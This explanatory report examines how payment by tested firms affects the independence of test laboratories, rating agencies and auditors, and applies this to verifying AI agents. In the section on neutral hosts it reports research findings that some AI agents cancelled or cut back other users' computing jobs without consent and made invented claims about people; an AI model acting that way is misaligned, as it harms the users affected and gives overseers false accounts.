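# Vendor-Pays Funding and the Independence of Third-Party Test Laboratories

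## Who tests, who pays and what independence means

Third-party testing is the examination of a product, a factory or a financial instrument by an organisation that neither makes it nor buys it. Laboratories test electrical equipment, agencies rate bonds, and auditors check company accounts. In many of these markets, the firm under examination chooses the tester and pays its bill. This is called vendor-pays funding, though the usual term for bonds is issuer-pays, because the issuer pays the rating agency. The practical argument for it is that the maker wants the certificate and has the money to pay for it. The worry is that the tester's income then comes from firms that hope to pass.

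The same arrangement is emerging in artificial intelligence. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that the companies building the most capable models largely decide what is assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what the public sees. Independent verification organisations are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI. Several American states have begun to legislate for them, so it matters a good deal what "independent" covers.

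### From the maker to the accreditation body

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), an international standard, classifies tests by the tester's relation to the product. A first-party test is done by the maker or by a consultant whom the maker controls. A second-party test is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, a consumer organisation or a regulator acting for the public. A third-party tester is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. The definition does not mention funding, so a laboratory whose income comes entirely from makers' fees is still a third party, provided the makers do not control it.

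ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a guide for the general public, describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. In accreditation, a higher body formally finds that the tester or certifier is competent and impartial.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, requires employers to use approved equipment of many kinds. OSHA has authority only over employers, so its rules place no obligation on equipment makers. A company that makes electrical equipment for American factories seeks approval because its customers cannot lawfully use the equipment without it. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the maker contacts one or more recognised private laboratories and asks each for a price and a delivery time. Lab shopping, the practice of trying several testers and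 keeping the best result, can start with this first round of quotations.

The chosen laboratory tells the maker which samples and documents to send. It tests the samples against a published safety standard. OSHA does not write these standards; organisations such as the American National Standards Institute publish many of them. If the equipment passes, the laboratory certifies it, authorises the maker to use the laboratory's mark, and later inspects the production line. OSHA accredits the laboratory, a process it calls "recognition". It reviews the laboratory's application, usually visits the site and invites public comment for 30 days. It then audits the laboratory regularly and requires a renewal every five years.

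| Step | Who does it | Who chooses them | Who sets the task | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A recognised laboratory | The maker | The published standard | The maker |
| Certification and production checks | The same laboratory | The maker | The standard and OSHA's rules | The maker |
| Recognition and audit of the laboratory | OSHA | Federal law | Federal regulation | The laboratory, in part, through fees |
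| Inspection of workplaces | OSHA officers | OSHA | OSHA's safety rules | The government |

Under OSHA's scheme, a maker can choose its laboratory, but the laboratory cannot choose a more lenient body to recognise it. Other schemes are looser. The ISO/IEC standard allows an accreditation body to draw its authority from contracts or market acceptance alone, which leaves room for more than one such body. OSHA also treats all laboratories recognised for a given standard as equally capable and does not rank them. A maker comparing quotations therefore gets no official help in telling a strict laboratory from a lenient one, and has little reason to want it.

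### The possible payers

Makers are not the only possible source of funding, and whoever pays for a test need not have the right to choose the tester. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank or broker by an outside "skilled person". According to Kalkar and colleagues, either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer, but the firm pays in both cases.

Buyers and investors have the strongest interest in an accurate result. But once a test result is known, everyone can use it, so each buyer does better if another one pays for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give this as a reason for shared audits of AI developers, which would let a company or government office rely on a common assessment instead of doing its own. Insurers are in a similar position but have more at stake, since they pay when things go wrong. Brundage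 and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether because they lack data about the risks. However, an insurer's interest is narrower than the public's, because it covers only the losses that its policies insure.

Vendors can also pay jointly, through an association that collects voluntary dues from its members. Germany's TÜV inspection companies grew out of nineteenth-century associations of steam-boiler owners. The International Accord on safety in garment factories has a similar arrangement, but the clothing brands that pay into it, on a sliding scale, are the factories' customers.

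Governments can pay from taxes, alone or with industry. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor industry, and keeps the committees that judge its research separate from both sponsors. An industry can also pay through a levy, which the law requires from every firm in a defined group. Listed companies and broker-dealers in the United States must pay "accounting support fees" to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and a company that refuses faces legal action. This levy funds the supervision of auditors, who correspond to the testers here, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

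### Four meanings of independence

OSHA requires its laboratories to have "complete independence" from manufacturers and vendors, even though the laboratories depend on their fees. This requirement makes sense only if independence means something other than financial independence, and people use the word in at least four different senses.

The most familiar kind of independence concerns ownership. The firm being tested should not own the tester or be able to give it orders, and the tester should not hold shares in the firm. The ISO/IEC standard defines independence roughly this way, as freedom from another's control or authority. It defines impartiality separately as objectivity about the outcome, which is presumably the reason people want independence.

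A tester can depend financially on a firm that has no ownership stake in it. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, is one example. A trust, legally separate from Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement. But all the money comes from Meta, which put in $130 million for the first six years and has added more since. Brundage and colleagues recommend that payment to auditors of AI developers never depend on the result and that no single client supply a large part of an auditor's revenue. Other professions set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below it, because there are so few frontier developers to serve. They also concede that an auditor paid regardless of the result still hopes for the next contract.

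Test laboratories can depend on vendors for more than money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, relies on donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and the tokens (the units in which developers meter use) to run them. A developer that stopped doing so could end a line of METR's work without affecting its finances.

A tester free to choose its methods decides which tests to run, with what equipment and against what standard. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that developing a test and conducting it are separate jobs, though the boundary is sometimes blurred. Different organisations can do the two jobs, as in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents by several governments' AI safety institutes. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that Kenya's institute built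 tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis. There is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects. None of the projects in which evaluators designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access reached more than partial independence.

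Freedom to publish is the easiest part of independence to lose, because a confidentiality clause is enough. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on their private information. Even a laboratory with its own building, its own methods and many clients cannot tell the public what it found if the client owns the report.

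### Why agents from different firms need testing together

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that uses tools such as a calendar, a shop or a code repository to carry out tasks for its user. Other people's agents increasingly use the same calendars and repositories, and testing each agent alone will not show what happens when they interact.

For *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) wrote 77 scenarios in which several users compete for something limited: a computing budget, a clinic's full appointment book, a group order with a spending cap, or the last slots before a software release. Either a single agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. Separate agents did worse for the group in all four settings, though not for every model in every version of a scenario. On the computing budget,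 a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while a team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. In the group orders, the single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the team did.

Much of the loss was recoverable. When the platform refused to let an agent place a group order until it had read its messages, Opus 5 succeeded in 73 per cent of the episodes it had previously failed, compared with 46 per cent on a plain rerun. In the clinic, better standing instructions helped the Opus 5 team outperform the single agent. But the fixes that worked differed between settings. Putting one agent in charge of checkout did almost nothing for the group orders, while a team lead helped a great deal with the computing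 budget.

Paliskara and colleagues report results for teams whose members all run on the same model, so the losses come from dividing the work, not from a clash between different developers' models. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that clash in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, where they paired agents that had made no prior agreement. In one of their games, a first agent sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and a second agent must guess. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first agent can give up 5 points to show its partner the animal, which guarantees a net score of 5. It can also switch a light on or off without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. If the partner reads the signal correctly with probability p and always guesses, the pair's expected score is 10p − 10(1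 − p), or 20p − 10 points. Signalling therefore beats the safe 5 only when p is above 0.75, and between strangers with two equally good codes p is about one half.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the light anyway, with "on" for cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog. Each reasoned that its own reading was the natural one. Gemini did well when paired with a copy of itself, since both copies used the same code, and a developer who tested only that pairing would have found nothing wrong. Hayler and colleagues treat success in this tiny game as necessary but far from sufficient for the real world. The problem is not limited to pairs from rival developers, because some models failed to coordinate even with themselves. Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2. When both agents were given a short written statement of coordination principles,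 pairs consistently took the safe 5. This remedy works only if rival developers adopt the same text, and someone has to check that it works between their agents.

### What a neutral host would do

Cross-testing means running agents from different developers together to see whether they work safely with each other. A neutral host is an organisation that runs these tests and that no participant controls.

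*Worse Together* gives a reason for wanting an independent referee. Two of its authors did the work in a fellowship programme of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the third works there. In the computing-budget episodes, they found that GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, against 0.59 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and never for Claude Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged whether there was consent, and they did not check its verdicts against human ones. There is no sign that the count is wrong. The paper prints the judge's instructions in full and reports Claude's own faults, including invented claims about people in more than half of the group-order episodes. Still, OpenAI and Alibaba, which make GPT and Qwen, could reasonably ask for a referee from outside Anthropic.

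The host would first have to receive the agents, each in a fixed version with its usual tools and permissions, and keep each firm's secrets from the others. The work grows quickly, since ten agents make 45 pairs and a new version of any one agent means reviewing nine of those pairs again. Kalkar and colleagues hold that a finding about one version should not carry over to the next without review, which in a cross-test would apply to a new version of either agent in the pair.

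The host would next choose the scenarios, and a small decision at this stage can change a firm's standing. In the clinic tests, when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, the GPT-5.6-sol team succeeded in 92.8 per cent of cases and the single agent in 96.8 per cent. When similar facts came over several calls, the team's success rate fell to 56.9 per cent and the single agent's only to 92.6 per cent. A host that ran only single-call scenarios would have reported almost no problem.

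The host would then have to run the tests, which is expensive. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 scenarios as a public benchmark. Running each scenario once in every arrangement they compared takes about 5.4 billion tokens, and 370 hours if the runs are done one after another. They say that most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments. A host could ask the developers for free tokens, but it would then depend on them much as METR does.

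Last, the host would have to say which agent failed, and this may be the hardest part. In the game with the light, neither code was wrong. On the computing budget, groups usually scored higher when agents interfered with others' jobs, so a host that looked only at the total would reward the behaviour users would most resent. In the group orders, the platform was partly at fault because its way of delivering messages let an agent pay before reading them. The host would need a written rule for assigning blame before the first run, and whoever drafted it would in effect decide which firms' products look dangerous. The developers have the most money to offer but also the most to lose from that rule, so it is unclear who could pay for the work without influencing how blame is assigned.

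## How payment by the tested firm can bias a result

Payment can bias a result in three ways. The tester may knowingly pass a bad product to keep a client, the client may try several testers and keep the best result, or the tester may lean towards the client without noticing.

### When a false pass pays

Suppose a maker has hired a laboratory and the product has failed its tests. The laboratory can report the failure and risk losing the client, or it can issue the certificate anyway. Call D the extra fee for a pass, and R the profit on future business that the laboratory would lose by failing the client. Let p be the chance that someone discovers the false pass, and L what the laboratory would then lose in fines, damages, accreditation and other clients. A laboratory that cares only about money will issue the false certificate when

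D + R > p × L

The ordinary fee does not appear because the laboratory earns it either way.

Suppose a laboratory charges the same for a pass and a fail, so that D is zero. The client is worth $300,000 in future profit, and discovery of a false pass would cost the laboratory $2,000,000. If the chance of discovery is 0.1, the expected loss is $200,000 and the laboratory would profit from a false pass. It would not profit at a chance of 0.2, where the expected loss is $400,000. The break-even chance is 0.15.

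Credit rating shows how payment by the tested firm can bias a result. Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's, said that banks paid only if the agency delivered the rating they wanted (quoted in Skreta and Veldkamp, *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, 2008). A bank that disagreed with Moody's could adjust its figures or try a competitor. The obvious remedy is to fix the fee before the test and make it payable whatever the result, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors of AI developers.

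Such a rule removes D but leaves R unchanged. If the laboratory in the example could also earn a $150,000 bonus for a pass, a false pass would be profitable whenever the chance of discovery was below 0.225. Banning the bonus lowers that threshold to 0.15, so the ban changes the laboratory's decision only when the chance of discovery is between 0.15 and 0.225. Below 0.15, the prospect of future business is enough to make a false pass profitable.

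The threat of losing future work is hard to ban, because no contract has to mention it. An article from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada describes a study of highly experienced auditors who had to judge a client's accounts while the client was negotiating a merger. In one version, the client asked them to consider their corrections in light of the merger. In another, the client told them to waive any further corrections and tied their continued engagement to the success of the talks. The researchers found that pressure from the client, and also from the auditors' own firm, made auditors scrutinize fairly aggressive accounting less.

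Other professions limit the share of revenue that can come from one client, which keeps the future business at stake (R) small. Taking the choice of tester away from the client also does this, because the client then has no future business to withhold. Inspections and repeat tests raise the chance of detecting a biased result (p). Raising the laboratory's loss if it is caught (L) has limited effect on its own, because once a penalty is large enough to bankrupt a small laboratory, increasing it adds no further deterrent.

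### Shopping among honest laboratories

Results can be biased even if no laboratory ever issues a false pass on purpose. Suppose that each laboratory is honest but imperfect, and wrongly passes a bad product with probability q. The maker of a bad product tries k laboratories and shows buyers only the best result. If the laboratories' errors are independent of one another, the chance that all of them reject the product is (1 − q)^k, and the chance that at least one passes it is

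1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.1 and k = 5, this comes to 41 per cent. The last column of the table shows the effect on buyers in a market where half of all products are bad, good products always pass, and every maker of a bad product shops around.

| Laboratories tried | Chance that a bad product gets a pass | Share of certified products that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
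| 3 | 27% | 21% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 39% |

The bias comes from the maker's freedom to discard results. An accreditation body that audited the laboratories one by one would not detect it, because each still errs one time in ten. Shopping among laboratories is less useful to the maker when they share methods and equipment, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. It is also less attractive when each test is expensive compared with what a certificate is worth.

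Skreta and Veldkamp modelled this process for securities. In their model, every agency produces an unbiased estimate of an asset's quality, and the issuer sees several ratings and discloses the most favourable before auctioning the asset. Ratings of a simple asset are close together, so the issuer gains little from shopping, but ratings of a complex asset are more spread out. As a rough illustration, if agencies' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s, the best of three ratings will exceed the true value by about 0.85s on average. Doubling the errors doubles the bias, even though each agency's estimate is still unbiased. More competition among agencies increases the bias because it gives the issuer more ratings to choose from.

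Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, yet until the years before the 2008 financial crisis upgrades were more common than downgrades. To explain this, Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that the incentive to shop for ratings did not take effect until securities became complicated enough. If they are right, a vendor-pays market can have a good record for decades and still be vulnerable when its products change.

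Tests of AI agents would probably be among the more complex ones. In the clinic scenarios of *Worse Together*, a team of agents looked reliable or poor depending on whether patients gave their facts in one call or several. Two honest hosts could easily choose different scenarios, and a developer with a choice of hosts would prefer the one whose scenarios made its agents look better.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models deliberate rating inflation and ratings shopping together. An agency may understate risk to win business, an issuer may buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. In the model, agencies inflate more when a larger share of investors is naive in this way, or when the expected damage to the agencies' reputation is smaller. Naive investors will pay more for a highly rated bond, so the rating is worth more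 to the issuer and the agency can charge more for it.

Bolton and colleagues also find that two agencies produce a worse outcome than a monopoly, both for investors and overall, even when the agencies' policy on inflation is the same. This is because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can go to the other. They recommend that the issuer pay before the agency proposes a rating, and that the law require publication of every rating the agency produces. Paying first removes D. Publication deals with shopping by letting investors see the ratings that the issuer would have discarded. They expect the two measures together to reduce the conflicts substantially. Some conflict would remain, because issuers would still choose the agency, which leaves R in place.

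### Whether reputation is enough

Rating agencies usually reply that deliberate laxity would be too dangerous, because investors would stop trusting them and issuers would then stop paying. In terms of the inequality, they claim that L is very large.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a formal model of an agency that rates securities repeatedly to examine whether reputation keeps the agency honest. It finds that reputation does so only if a large enough part of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency has too much to gain from lax ratings. Independent evaluators of advanced AI would be in a similar position, because there are few developers to serve and the product is complex. The paper proposes a "platform-pays" model, which puts a trading platform between the issuer and the agency.

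Economists disagree about how much payment by the rated firm biases ratings. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley built a model in which reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments. Some distortion remains because whoever buys a rating need not reveal it, but they blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than payment by issuers. Their point about regulators carries over to product testing. A laboratory known to be lenient should lose customers if buyers want a certificate for the information in it, but buyers who want one only because the law requires it have no reason to mind the leniency. American employers are roughly in the latter position, since OSHA treats the marks of all recognised laboratories as equally good.

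The value of reputation may also vary over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro point out in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that it depends on fee income, the likelihood of default, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. In the inequality, suppose that a boom raises the client's future business from $300,000 to $400,000, and that fewer defaults cut the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.1. The gain from a false pass then goes from $100,000 below the expected loss to $200,000 above it.

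*Auditor reputation building* (Mayhew, 2001) supports the view that reputation works only under some conditions. Participants played auditors in experimental markets. When building a good name brought a nearly immediate reward, auditors' reputations formed in every session. When participants had to sustain the effort, reputations formed in fewer than half of the sessions. A laboratory's good name takes years to earn, and the buyers who benefit from it seldom hire the laboratory themselves.

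### The case for letting the seller pay

Vendor payment is common despite these faults, partly because a test result is a public good. One person's use of it does not use it up, and it is hard to keep from people who have not paid. Suppose a test costs $20,000 and would save each of 1,000 buyers $50. Together they would save $50,000, so the test is worth doing, but no single buyer will spend $20,000 to save $50, and each would rather read a result that someone else has bought. The maker can recover the expense if a pass lets it charge $30 more, since 1,000 sales would then bring in an extra $30,000.

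The same problem may have helped end investor payment for credit ratings. Agencies originally sold ratings to investors but began charging issuers in the 1970s. One explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy to share ratings without paying, though nobody has established the cause.

Stahl and Strausz (2017) make a second argument for seller payment in *Certification and Market Transparency*. They claim that certification ordered by sellers can inform the market better, regardless of who can afford it. Their model has one seller, who knows the quality of a good, and one buyer, who does not. A certifier can truthfully reveal the quality for a fee. In one version only the seller can order the certificate, and in the other only the buyer can.

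In an illustrative market, a high-quality good is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 50 to make, while a low-quality good is worth 20 and costs nothing to make. One good in four is of high quality. Without a certificate, the buyer will pay no more than 40, the average value of a good of unknown quality. This is less than the 50 it costs to make a high-quality good, so its maker leaves the market.

When the seller orders the certificate, the maker of a high-quality good gets one and sells at 100. The maker of a low-quality good does not, since a truthful certificate would only confirm its low quality. A buyer who sees no certificate can conclude that the good is poor and offer 20. The buyer therefore learns the quality of every good, including the three in four that nobody tested.

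If only the buyer can order a certificate, a missing certificate gives no information about the good's quality. The buyer uses certification to check whether a high price is justified. In the model's predicted outcome, sellers of high-quality goods ask 60, and so do a third of those with low-quality goods. At that price, a buyer has an even chance of getting a low-quality good. The buyer orders a test two times out of three and otherwise buys without one. Buyers want a test most when they are most unsure, so the certifier gains by setting the fee that leaves them at even odds.

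The table compares the two arrangements when each test costs the certifier 10.

| | Seller orders the certificate | Buyer orders the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier's fee | 50 | 20 |
| Certifier's average profit per good | 10 | 3.3 |
| Total gain from trade per good, after testing costs | 25 | 20.8 |
| Goods that the buyer knowingly rejects | None | Poor goods offered at 60 and tested |

Stahl and Strausz see no need for a regulator to impose seller payment on a commercial market, because the certifier also earns more when sellers pay. They had already reported in *Who Should Pay for Certification?* (2011) that the conclusion holds with imperfect tests, more complicated prices and a market with many buyers.

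A subsidy for the tests can reverse the ranking. In the example, where a test costs 10, buyer certification gives the larger total gain if the buyer's fee falls below about 6. Cheap inspection deters most sellers of poor goods from asking a high price, and testing costs fall because the buyer does not have to inspect every time. Stahl and Strausz use this result to defend consumer organisations such as Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany. These organisations sell their findings to consumers and carry no advertising from producers in their magazines, but they also receive donations or public money. Stiftung Warentest had 39.5 million euros of sales revenue in 2012 and a government subsidy of 3.5 million.

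The model assumes an honest certifier, which limits where this argument applies. Stahl and Strausz call capture a primary concern but leave it out because, they say, it depends on the details of each market. They add that a buyer would also like to influence the certificate, to push the price down. For credit ratings, they conclude that a return to investor payment is justified only if capture is significantly worse when issuers pay. The model cannot settle that empirical question.

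In some markets, it is fair to assume that certifiers are honest. Car manufacturers buy specially designed parts, and the supplier requests the testing in about 80 per cent of cases. Faults show up in use, so a certifier who cheated would probably be caught. This means p in the inequality is high and seller payment does little harm. A false pass is much harder to detect where failures are rare or slow to appear.

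Certification in the model is also voluntary. Buyers can learn from the absence of a certificate because a maker of poor goods can go without one and sell at a low price. Where the law requires a certificate before a product can be sold or used, that maker has to find a laboratory that will pass the product or leave the market. Compulsory certification therefore weakens this argument for seller payment and strengthens the motive to shop for a lenient laboratory.

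A test can be unfair even when the seller does not pay for it. Stiftung Warentest used to order the products it tested directly from their makers. It found that makers were manipulating the samples, and it now buys them in shops. A host that tested AI agents could not easily do the same if it needed access that only the developer could grant.

### Laboratory experiments on bias

The inequality describes a tester who knows the right answer and decides whether to report it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people paid by one side still know the right answer.

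Their first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases in which accounting rules gave no clear solution. In one, a sports retailer had counted all the fees from three-year and lifetime memberships as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. The difference is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.037). When the auditors gave their own figures for the correct accounting, those working for the company gave figures somewhat more favourable to it, but this difference could have been due to chance.

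The cases were hypothetical, and no one could be sued or fired over them. But a single line about who had hired the auditors made a difference even though they had reasons to be on guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

The second experiment separated money from affiliation. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same description of a company for sale, which a panel of eight professors had valued at $14 million. Each agent first advised their client, then gave the experimenters a private valuation. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the professors' figure, so at that stage they had a financial reason to be honest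 and none to favor their client.

Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a fixed $9, some a share linked to the price, and some a small payment plus whatever future business the client chose to award, worth up to $10. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, so agents on a fixed fee also favored their clients. Most agents suspected some bias in themselves but badly underestimated it. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts'.

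Payment seems to have had more effect on the advice agents openly gave their clients. A little over half of the agents who hoped for future business urged the client to take a more extreme position, compared with a little over a quarter of those on a fixed fee. Each group had fewer than twenty agents, so these shares are rough, but they fit the idea that R affects what a tester reports.

In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a fixed $9 and the researchers instead varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their client, some only exchanged papers, and some spent a few minutes getting to know the client. The private valuations again differed, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Agents who never met their clients were less biased on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. Of all the agents, 57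 per cent bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25 per cent of all the valuations were that close.

These results are a problem for any plan that relies on penalties. A larger L deters a tester who is considering a false pass, but does little to correct an error the tester cannot see. Moore and colleagues add that a client's displeasure is immediate and certain, whereas punishment is distant and unlikely. They conclude that ending the allegiance may be the only cure, which goes further than their evidence. Unlike a test laboratory, the agents in the second and third experiments began as advocates, and they may have kept to their public position in private to be consistent. Other researchers dispute the strong form of the claim. King (2002) designed *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* to test the assertion that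 auditors cannot be impartial, and Moore and colleagues count King among those who think outside accountability can offset the bias.

Changing who chooses the tester has a clearer effect. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (2004), Mayhew and Pike set up experimental markets in which they could directly observe whether an auditor had given up independence. Transferring the power to hire and fire auditors from managers to investors significantly reduced the proportion of violations. Fewer violations also increased the participants' total gain, so the benefit was not simply a transfer from managers.

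Mayhew and Pike gave the choice to the people who rely on the audit. But investors in a real company are scattered and may not bother to choose well. In the more recent *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés tested what happens when the firm loses the choice but still pays, using audits of suppliers' social responsibility, such as their treatment of workers. They paired firms and auditors at random in two treatments and let the firm pick its auditor in a third, showing players one another's past decisions so that reputations could form. They found that taking the choice away from the supplier was critical to detecting bad practices, particularly where the risk of them was high. This might be enough to reduce leniency even if the supplier still pays, which is also the idea behind the random assignment of auditors in a field experiment in Gujarat.

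## Choosing among testers: credit rating agencies

Credit rating is a useful market for studying vendor payment because several agencies often rate the same bond, so researchers can compare their ratings. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and its rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) uses a scale that runs from AAA, for the safest debt, to D, for debt in default. Bonds rated BBB− or above count as "investment grade" and the rest as speculative. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that this boundary matters because many pension and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and the capital that banks and insurers must keep depends on the ratings of the securities they own.

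### How an issuer buys a rating

For an ordinary corporate bond, the issuer (the company or bank that borrows by selling the bond) pays the rating agency a large fee for the first rating and a smaller fee each year afterwards. Becker and Milbourn report that in 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points of the sum borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so rating a $1 billion bond would have cost up to $425,000. S&P would also consider other terms for issuers that brought it a lot of business. The agency publishes the rating, and investors use it for free.

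Companies that sell taxable corporate bonds to the American public have little ability to shop for favorable ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all of these bonds whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer that refuses to pay still gets a published rating and loses only the chance to give the analysts private information.

The process is different for structured products such as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds, which before 2008 often meant mortgage debt, and sells claims on the pool's income in layers called tranches. The top tranche is paid first, and the bottom ones absorb the first losses. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how the bank arranging a CDO obtained its ratings. The bank sent an outline of the deal to the business manager at one or more agencies, who passed it to an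 analyst for a preliminary view. The bank often knew what to expect, because the agencies let arrangers use their rating software for free. If an agency took the job, the bank sent the agency's rating committee more detail, and the two sides might discuss the model's assumptions. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small contract-breaking fee and try another agency. Otherwise the agency released preliminary ratings, and the bank priced and sold the tranches. The prospectus typically made the sale conditional on minimum ratings from particular agencies.

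*Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) quotes a 2008 report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on how agencies earned their fees. An agency typically received its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes got a smaller payment for the analysis. Most of the fee was therefore part of D, the extra income from a result the client would accept, in the previous section's inequality. Other agencies could not easily correct a generous rating with an unsolicited one, because the issuer could withhold the data on the underlying loans. An AI developer that controls access to its agent is in much the same position as a CDO issuer.

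### Why issuers came to pay

Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Becker and Milbourn cite the economist Lawrence White for the photocopier explanation mentioned earlier. White noticed that cheap copying spread in the same years.

Free-riding still limits investor payment. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, models competition between the two kinds of agency. In the model, issuer-paid agencies inflate their ratings and investor-paid agencies are more accurate. The investor-paid agencies still do not take over the market, because some investors free-ride on those who subscribe, and issuers and their agencies adapt to the competition. Bongaerts concludes that investor-paid ratings reduce total welfare because both kinds of agency spend money finding out the same thing. These results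 depend on the model's assumptions, but they would help explain why investor-paid agencies have remained small.

### One agency under two payers

For four years, until July 1974, bond issuers paid Moody's for its ratings while others paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P also began to charge issuers, Moody's tended to rate a given bond higher than S&P did. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

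S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The rise cut the interest rate on the debt by roughly 10 basis points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

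This is the clearest evidence on how the payer affects ratings, because the agency stayed the same while its source of income changed. Using Moody's as the benchmark also removes the effect of anything that changed both agencies' ratings, such as a recession, but not the effect of an event that changed only S&P's. The comparison cannot show which ratings were right. If S&P had been too strict while investors paid, moving up to Moody's level would have made its ratings more accurate. That explanation is less likely because the rise was concentrated among the more lucrative bonds, and excessive strictness should have affected ratings with low and high fees alike.

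### Mortgage products before 2008

Griffin and Tang obtained the data that one of the three large agencies had used to rate 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The agency's model calculated how much of each CDO could be rated AAA. The model's results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang ran to check it, but only 0.49 with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

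In 84 per cent of cases the agency approved a larger AAA tranche than the model allowed, which favoured the issuer. The average adjustment was 12.1 per cent of the deal, or $121 million on a CDO of $1 billion. In the fifth of CDOs with the weakest model results, the AAA tranche averaged 42.6 per cent under the model, but the agency approved 69.4 per cent. In the strongest fifth, where the model already allowed 85.3 per cent, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, CDOs with quite different structures had AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

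An analyst may make an honest adjustment for something the model leaves out, but the manager's experience, bond insurance and other investor protections did not explain the adjustments, and the CDOs with larger ones suffered more downgrades by July 2009. Griffin and Tang also found that only 1.4 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs completed before April 2007 met the agency's own reported default standard for AAA. Most met only the AA standard. They estimate that, without the adjustments and with the agency's standard applied, the AAA tranches would have deserved BBB on average and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less. Griffin and Tang also reported the upward adjustments and the worse downgrades that followed in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012.

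Issuers paid for the ratings in this market, so the study has no investor-paid group for comparison. It shows that the agency used its discretion mostly in one direction, but it cannot distinguish client pressure from sincere optimism about house prices.

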